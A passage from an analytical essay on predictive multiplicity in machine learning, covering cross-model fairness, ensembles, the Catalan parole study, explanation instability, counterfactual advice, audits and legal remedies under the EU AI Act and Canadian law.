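Here p is the true probability of the favourable outcome for someone with that person's recorded characteristics, and C is a constant that depends on the data and the tolerance. The chance of a reversal is one half when p is 0.5 and falls as p moves towards 0 or 1. On German Credit with a tight tolerance, people whose p was below 0.4 or above 0.6 almost never had their prediction reversed. With a looser tolerance, people whose p was anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 had a noticeable chance of reversal. The ensemble does not take these differences in the chance of reversal into account.

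These percentages describe the largest possible set of models, many of which ordinary training would never produce. Dai and colleagues also found that searching for fairness between groups can concentrate the reversals on one group. On German Credit, with a tolerance of 0.4 points, random selection reversed predictions for 6.2% of women and 5.1% of men. The model that gave both groups the same rate of favourable predictions reversed predictions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men.

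### A test on prison records

Singh and Castillo's study of Catalan prison records is the only one of these studies to examine a system in use. On average, two of their 78 models agreed on 91% of predictions. They also derived the lowest average agreement that a set of models can have, given the models' error rates. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, it is roughly 54%. The actual models agreed far more because they tended to make the same mistakes.

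Singh and Castillo then gave each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the models. For a yes-or-no prediction, this is the same rule as the fair-by-design ensemble. Among 1,881 people released in 2019, the rule was 71.2% accurate, compared with an average of 64.6% for single models optimised for predictive performance. The error rates imply that it newly favoured about 203 people who did not return to prison and about 77 who did. That is a net gain of about 126 correct predictions, or nearly seven percentage points.

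This is weaker support for the ensemble than it appears, because 71% of the people in the test did not return to prison, so treating everyone as low risk would have been about as accurate. A fairer comparison uses balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, which is 50% for a rule that treats everyone as low risk. It was 70.6% for the lowest-risk rule and 70.0% for the single models, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. The lowest-risk rule mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. The share of non-returners wrongly classed as high risk fell from 43.0% to 27.8%, while the share of returners wrongly classed as low risk rose from 17.0% to 31.1%.

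The rule also benefited from an imbalance in the training data. For the most recent years, Singh and Castillo could include people who had already returned to prison, but not those who had stayed out, because the five-year observation period had not ended. Over half of the training cases were therefore people who had returned, and the models predicted return too often. On the training data, the rule lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 72.3%. Singh and Castillo reply that any system trained on recent releases will face this imbalance. That is a good reason to correct for it, but a developer could also do that by adjusting a single model's threshold.

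### Restricting the models

Because the ensemble performs so poorly with flexible families of models, Sokol and colleagues would rather restrict those families. A developer can limit the depth of a decision tree or the number of factors in a linear model, or require a nearest-neighbour classifier to use at least 42 neighbours instead of one. The researchers prefer restrictions that reflect knowledge of the subject, such as monotonicity, which means that increasing a factor can move the prediction in only one direction.

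The Catalan study gives this remedy some support. Singh and Castillo allowed only non-negative whole-number weights, so that an adverse factor could never lower a prisoner's risk score. These simple models were 64.6% accurate on the test data, compared with 63.6% for a more complex method based on boosted trees, so the restrictions did not reduce accuracy. Singh and Castillo think the restrictions may also help explain why the models agreed so often, but they did not test this by removing them. Even with the restrictions, the models disagreed about three people in ten.

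A developer can also narrow the band by ranking several measures, for example comparing models on accuracy first, then breaking ties with precision (the share of people given the favourable outcome who deserve it) and recall. This cannot separate models with identical confusion matrices. Sokol and colleagues consider choosing by such scores a stopgap, because the order of the measures is unlikely to have any basis in the problem itself.

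### Making the models agree

A developer can edit models instead of choosing between them. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) trained several kinds of model and kept the best 25. Their procedure repeatedly takes the two models that disagree most and finds the cases where one gives a notably higher probability than the other. It uses known outcomes to determine which model does worse on those cases, then shifts that model's predictions towards the outcomes and the average prediction of all 25 models. It keeps the change only if the model's error falls.

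This made pairs of models give clearly different probabilities 99.67% less often on Adult and 99.77% less often on the ProPublica re-arrest data. Accuracy rose by 0.28% on Adult and fell by 0.73% on the re-arrest data, relative to averaging the original models.

The procedure uses information that overall accuracy does not show. Suppose models A and B are equally accurate, and most of the people whom only A accepts are deserving. Then most of the people whom only B accepts must also be deserving, and accepting both groups would be more accurate than using either model alone. If most people in both groups are undeserving, refusing both would be more accurate. A developer with enough labelled cases can therefore check whether the ensemble is worth using before adopting it.

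But reconciliation does not satisfy Sokol and colleagues' definition. The original versions of the 25 edited models remain in the family, and one of them may still favour someone whom the edited versions reject.

In *Reimagining Meaningful Model Multiplicity*, Globus-Harris and Garg ask only whether any competing model can do better than the most accurate one for a particular group, which avoids a search for all the good models. They prove that none can if the predictions satisfy multiaccuracy, a condition that rules out systematic errors across specified combinations of groups and models. This would address a complaint from a group that could point to a better model, but not one from an individual who can point only to an equally good model.

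### Referring cases to people

Sokol and colleagues also suggest that a model could abstain on cases in the disputable region and pass them to a human expert. The cost depends on how many cases need review. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) tested a way to select these cases. They average the predictions of several models and measure how far the average is from the dividing line. They then subtract a penalty if small changes to the input alter the predictions, and refer any case with a low score.

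In Banerjee and colleagues' main example, models decided whether two sentences mean the same thing. With no cases referred to a person, a combination of 100 models got 17.4% of them wrong. Raising the threshold for automatic decisions reduced the share of errors that escaped review almost to zero. To set the threshold in practice, they allowed the referral rate to exceed the models' error rate by up to 15 percentage points, which here means referring nearly a third of cases. Small combinations did nearly as well as the full 100, and most of the improvement came between three and ten models.

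Those results assume that the reviewer is always right, which is generous for parole. Singh and Castillo cite evidence that both experts and laypeople tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending, so a prisoner whom the ensemble would favour might do worse with a human reviewer.

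## What multiplicity does to explanations and to accountability

A reviewer who takes over a disputed case and the person it concerns will both want to know why the model decided as it did. When several models are equally accurate, even a correct explanation may not justify the decision. *Model multiplicity* gives an example from Anders and colleagues, in which two credit-scoring models make the same prediction in every case, but one bases its decisions on gender and the other on income and tax payments. A refused applicant would learn from an accurate explanation of the first model that she may be a victim of discrimination, and from one of the second that she needs to earn more and keep up with her taxes.

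Both models satisfy cross-model fairness, because the requirement applies only to their decisions, not to how they reach them. A bank could therefore meet it and still choose whichever model has the more acceptable explanation. Black and colleagues warn that choosing models on accuracy alone could mask intentional discrimination. They also point out that models with different dividing lines will disagree about some possible case, whether or not it appears in the data. For example, if every high earner in the bank's records is a man, the two models could agree about all of them but disagree about the first woman who earns as much.

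An explanation justifies even less when the models disagree about the result. A bank might truthfully tell P that model A refused them because of a short employment history. But model B accepts P with the same history, so the bank also needs a reason for using A rather than B. The bank could get that reason from the meta-rules that Black and colleagues propose, but not from an explanation of A.

### Different reasons for the same prediction

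Sokol and colleagues say little about explanations in their fairness paper. They cite two earlier studies to show that multiplicity affects explanations, one on the importance of individual factors and one on advice to applicants.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied attribution methods, which give each factor a number for its importance to a prediction. They trained 100 small neural networks on each of three data sets (on dry beans, breast tumours and radar signals) and 20 larger ones on news articles. Within each data set, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers kept those whose accuracy was within 5% of the best and found that their outputs were nearly indistinguishable. They then measured how far apart the explanations of two networks, f and f′, were on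 average:

D(f, f′) = (1/|X|) Σₓ d(φ(f, x), φ(f′, x))

φ is the attribution method, and d is the distance between two explanations, based for example on how many of their most important factors they share. X contains only cases that both networks label the same way, so D measures differences in reasons, not decisions. The explanations varied greatly in most comparisons.

Müller and colleagues also found two sources of inconsistency unrelated to the choice of model. Different attribution methods often gave different explanations of the same network. Some methods rely on random sampling, and for many networks the default settings of a popular software package used too few samples for stable results. An auditor who finds conflicting explanations must rule out both causes before blaming multiplicity. The data sets have little to do with credit or parole, so the study shows that a trivial choice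 can change the reasons, but not how often this happens to loan applicants.

Sokol and colleagues argue that cross-model fairness would spare people the need to contest decisions on the ground that the model is not unique. This holds for the decisions themselves, but the reasons people receive could still depend on which model the developer picked.

### Advice that stops working

The other study concerns counterfactual explanations, which state how a case would have to differ for the model to decide it the other way. A bank might tell a refused applicant that it would have lent to them if they had three credit cards instead of five, or debts of $1,000 instead of $3,250. Many people would take this as advice. But if the bank replaces its model before they reapply, the new model may refuse them even though they made the suggested change.

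Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, compared two ways of generating advice on how an applicant could reverse a decision. The first looks for the smallest change that would work, which tends to leave the applicant only just over the model's dividing line. The advice may then fail under an equally accurate model whose line is slightly further away. The second considers only combinations of characteristics that occur in realistic data. It usually asks for a larger change, though less than twice as large under idealised assumptions. On real data, advice from the second method was more likely to still work under a different model.

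Pawelczyk and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the average change needed to satisfy two models at once. The limit depends on how the models treat the people they refuse, including how much the two models' scores for those people differ, and not directly on overall error rates. So if a bank knows only that its new model is as accurate as the old one, it can infer little about whether its earlier advice still works.

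Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, describe a method that gives advice meant to hold for a whole Rashomon set. They define the set by training loss, a measure of how badly a model fits the training data, and include every model whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the lowest. Because they cannot search this set directly, they approximate it with an ellipsoid centred on the original model. For a linear model, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to an application x is:

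lowest score = θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x)

The first term is the original model's score, calculated with its weights θ̂. H describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights change. The second term is a safety margin, which is large when the data only weakly constrain the weights that matter for x. ElliCE searches for the smallest change to the application that raises the lowest score to the acceptance threshold, so that every model in the ellipsoid accepts the revised application.

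Replacing the minus sign with a plus gives the highest score any model in the ellipsoid assigns. An applicant whose lowest score is below the threshold and whose highest is above it falls in the disputable region. Suppose the threshold is 0, P's score is −0.3 and the margin is 0.8, so P's scores range from −1.1 to 0.5. The fair-by-design ensemble would accept P now, whereas ElliCE's advice would be to raise the score to about 0.8, if the margin stayed the same. ElliCE makes the advice more reliable, but it leaves the applicant to overcome the uncertainty about which model is right, a burden Sokol and colleagues would place on the model's maker.

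Turbal and colleagues tested ElliCE on nine data sets and counted a recommendation as robust only if it worked on every model in a test collection. With neural networks on FICO data about home-equity credit, all of ElliCE's recommendations passed, both when the researchers retrained the networks and when they altered the networks' weights. T:Rex, an earlier method, scored 83% with the retrained networks and 0% with the altered ones. On German Credit, ElliCE had little room to improve on the two competing methods, which already scored between 98% and 100% on the same tests.

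Robust advice usually requires people to make larger changes. On the FICO data, the changes needed to withstand altered weights were over 80% larger than those T:Rex recommended. Turbal and colleagues proved that, for linear models, a higher tolerance always requires a larger change. ElliCE also lets users rule out impossible recommendations. One of its first suggestions on German Credit was to change the applicant's age. After the researchers ruled that out, it recommended a smaller loan over a shorter period.

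The guarantee covers the ellipsoid, not the true Rashomon set. For neural networks, ElliCE varies only the weights of the final layer, so it captures alternatives close to the original network and may miss very different ones. The guarantee does not apply if a bank switches to another kind of model.

### Whether interpretable models are unique

Sokol and colleagues recommend ante-hoc interpretability, which means restricting a model's form so that people can follow it directly, instead of explaining an opaque model afterwards. Their main reason in the fairness paper is that such restrictions leave fewer alternative models. They add that predictions from a suitably restricted model are easy to justify. In a 2023 workshop paper subtitled *Transparency Is Necessary but Insufficient for Comprehensibility*, Sokol and Julia Vogt argue that people may still not understand a model they can inspect.

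In *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, Sokol, Small and Xuan (2025) examine a different kind of multiplicity, the many routes by which a person could get a favourable decision from a single, fixed model. A refused borrower might qualify by taking a full-time job or by getting a degree, but starting on one route can close off the other. The researchers therefore favour first steps that keep several routes open. Having many routes gives the borrower more choice but no grounds for complaint about the model, since all the routes end in acceptance by the same one.

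The evidence suggests that interpretable models can be far from unique. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel and colleagues report an exhaustive search of sparse decision trees, which are small enough to read, on the ProPublica re-arrest data. More than two million trees were comparably accurate, and they gave conflicting predictions to 52% of people. Marx and colleagues' linear models, which are also easy to read, did so for 44%.

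An interpretable model makes the choice between models visible. A defendant who can see how much weight a model gives to being young can ask why. Restrictions based on subject knowledge, such as monotonicity, help more than interpretability alone, because they also give the developer a reason for excluding the other models.

### Letting people challenge a model

Sokol and colleagues suggest treating cross-model fairness as a contest between a model's maker and the people the model rejects.

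1. The maker discloses the model family, including all the restrictions on it, and the accuracy that a model must reach. Sokol and colleagues mention only the family explicitly, but a challenger could not take part without knowing the required accuracy.
2. A refused person looks for another model in the family that has this accuracy and accepts them. A group of people can pool their efforts, or an oversight body with full access can search on their behalf.
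3. The maker tries to prevent further claims by shrinking the disputable region, for example by tightening the restrictions or testing accuracy on more representative cases.

Sokol and colleagues mention the Ad Observatory and Gender Shades projects as examples of collective action. They expect the contest to make models more accountable and robust. But it might not help the challenger, because the maker could respond by excluding the model the challenger found. The proposal would need a rule about what a successful challenger receives.

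The maker would also have to share data, which may conflict with trade secrets. Sokol and colleagues consider each kind separately.

| Data | Does the maker have to release it? |
|---|---|
| Training data | Yes, at least in part, because challengers need it to build a model. The maker could give it to oversight bodies only. |
| Performance validation set | No. Challengers can submit their models for testing, as in a machine learning competition. |
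| Fairness validation set | No, but publishing it may build trust and help outsiders find disputed cases. |

A more serious objection is that every challenger would win if the family of models were flexible enough to favour everyone. Sokol and colleagues again answer that the maker must restrict the family, because otherwise too many people could "abuse this notion and claim unfair treatment".

But a maker who sets the limits on the model family can also make a challenge impossible to win. The formal definition of a family allows restrictions on both the settings and the training procedure, so a bank could fix every setting and the random seed, leave exactly one model in the family, and satisfy cross-model fairness automatically. Sokol and colleagues want restrictions that reflect the process behind the data, and a fixed seed clearly does not. Someone independent of the maker would therefore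 have to judge whether each restriction is justified. An oversight body would be more useful for this than many individual challengers.

### Whether audits are feasible

For simple models, an auditor may not need an enormous search. Frohnapfel and colleagues found an ambiguity of 48% with a varied set of 500 trees, compared with 52% for the full set of two million. If everyone with conflicting predictions in the small set also had them in the full set, the small set missed about one in 13 of the people affected.

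In an experiment with artificial data, Frohnapfel and colleagues found that varying the training data mattered more than training more models. They made half of the cases impossible to classify, so that good models ought to split evenly on them. When they trained 10,000 trees on the same data, the trees disagreed far too little. With only 200 trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data, they came close to the right level of disagreement. This creates a difficulty for Sokol and colleagues' contest, because their definition of a model family keeps the training data fixed. Unless the rules allowed resampling, a maker could reject a challenger's model because it was trained on a resampled data set.

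For individual cases, the same researchers propose the conflict ratio, the share of models that reach the less common decision, which is at most 50%. If 40 of 500 models would accept an applicant and 460 would refuse, the ratio is 8%. A ratio above zero proves that the models disagree, but a ratio of zero may only mean that the auditor's set of models was too small or too uniform. An audit can therefore support a person's complaint more easily than it can clear a model.

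The strength of that support also depends on the tolerance chosen. In the artificial experiment and another on employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best. The best model on the employment data was 77.6% accurate, so the set could include models that were only about 68% accurate. A bank could reasonably reply that such a model is not a serious alternative.

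Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, are more pessimistic. They consider it impractical to train many copies of a large model, and give the example of HireVue, a recruitment company that assesses candidates from text and video interviews. They see promise in a technique that needs less computation, which randomly switches off parts of one trained network to approximate a collection of models. The two assessments are compatible because credit and parole models often use a small table of facts about each person. Training a few hundred such models is realistic for a company or regulator, though probably not for a refused applicant.

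Ganesh and colleagues also tested multiplicity on 2,779 job applications to Canadian companies. As in the artificial experiment, varying only one element of training, here the random seed, understated the disagreement. When they required models to be similar in fairness between groups as well as in accuracy, the 20 models they collected disagreed more. An extra requirement can only shrink the full set of acceptable models, but the models a developer finds may still vary more. Developers should therefore check that a new restriction reduces disagreement before relying on it.

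### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used in employment and access to essential services, to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the documentation that providers prepare for the authorities must cover the system's accuracy for "specific persons". Under Article 13, providers must give similar information, "when appropriate", to the organisations that use the system. Frohnapfel and colleagues read these provisions as calling for individual assessments, and argue that predictive multiplicity is a suitable way to make them. But both provisions refer to specific persons "or groups of persons", so a provider might argue that group figures are enough. The Act does not set out how to choose the individuals, and these provisions do not mention multiplicity.

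The researchers propose that providers supply a tool for calculating the conflict ratio of anyone the system assesses, and that organisations using the system involve a person when the ratio is high. They acknowledge that the second recommendation goes beyond the Act. Even if everyone followed both, the information would go to authorities and to organisations such as banks. The articles of the Act they examine do not entitle a refused applicant to see it or to search for a more favourable model, as the kind of challenge Sokol and colleagues describe would require.

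Ganesh and colleagues look for a remedy in Canadian anti-discrimination law. They imagine an Ontario employer with two hiring models that are equally accurate and equally fair between groups, but give conflicting decisions more often for candidates from an ethnic minority. Canadian courts require a rejected candidate to show that they have a protected characteristic, that they suffered an adverse impact, and that the characteristic was a factor in it. Ganesh and colleagues argue that unpredictability is itself an adverse impact. An employer might tell a candidate to get more experience, then update its model and expect another degree instead. If this happens more often to minority candidates, they have less chance to plan and improve their prospects.

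This would establish only a prima facie case of discrimination, and the employer could still try to justify its practice. Ganesh and colleagues had no real cases to draw on, and they assume for simplicity that the employer has told the candidate about the competing models. In practice, a rejected candidate would rarely know that competing models existed. The argument also depends on a difference between groups, so it would not help someone like P, whose outcome differs between models for reasons unrelated to any protected characteristic.
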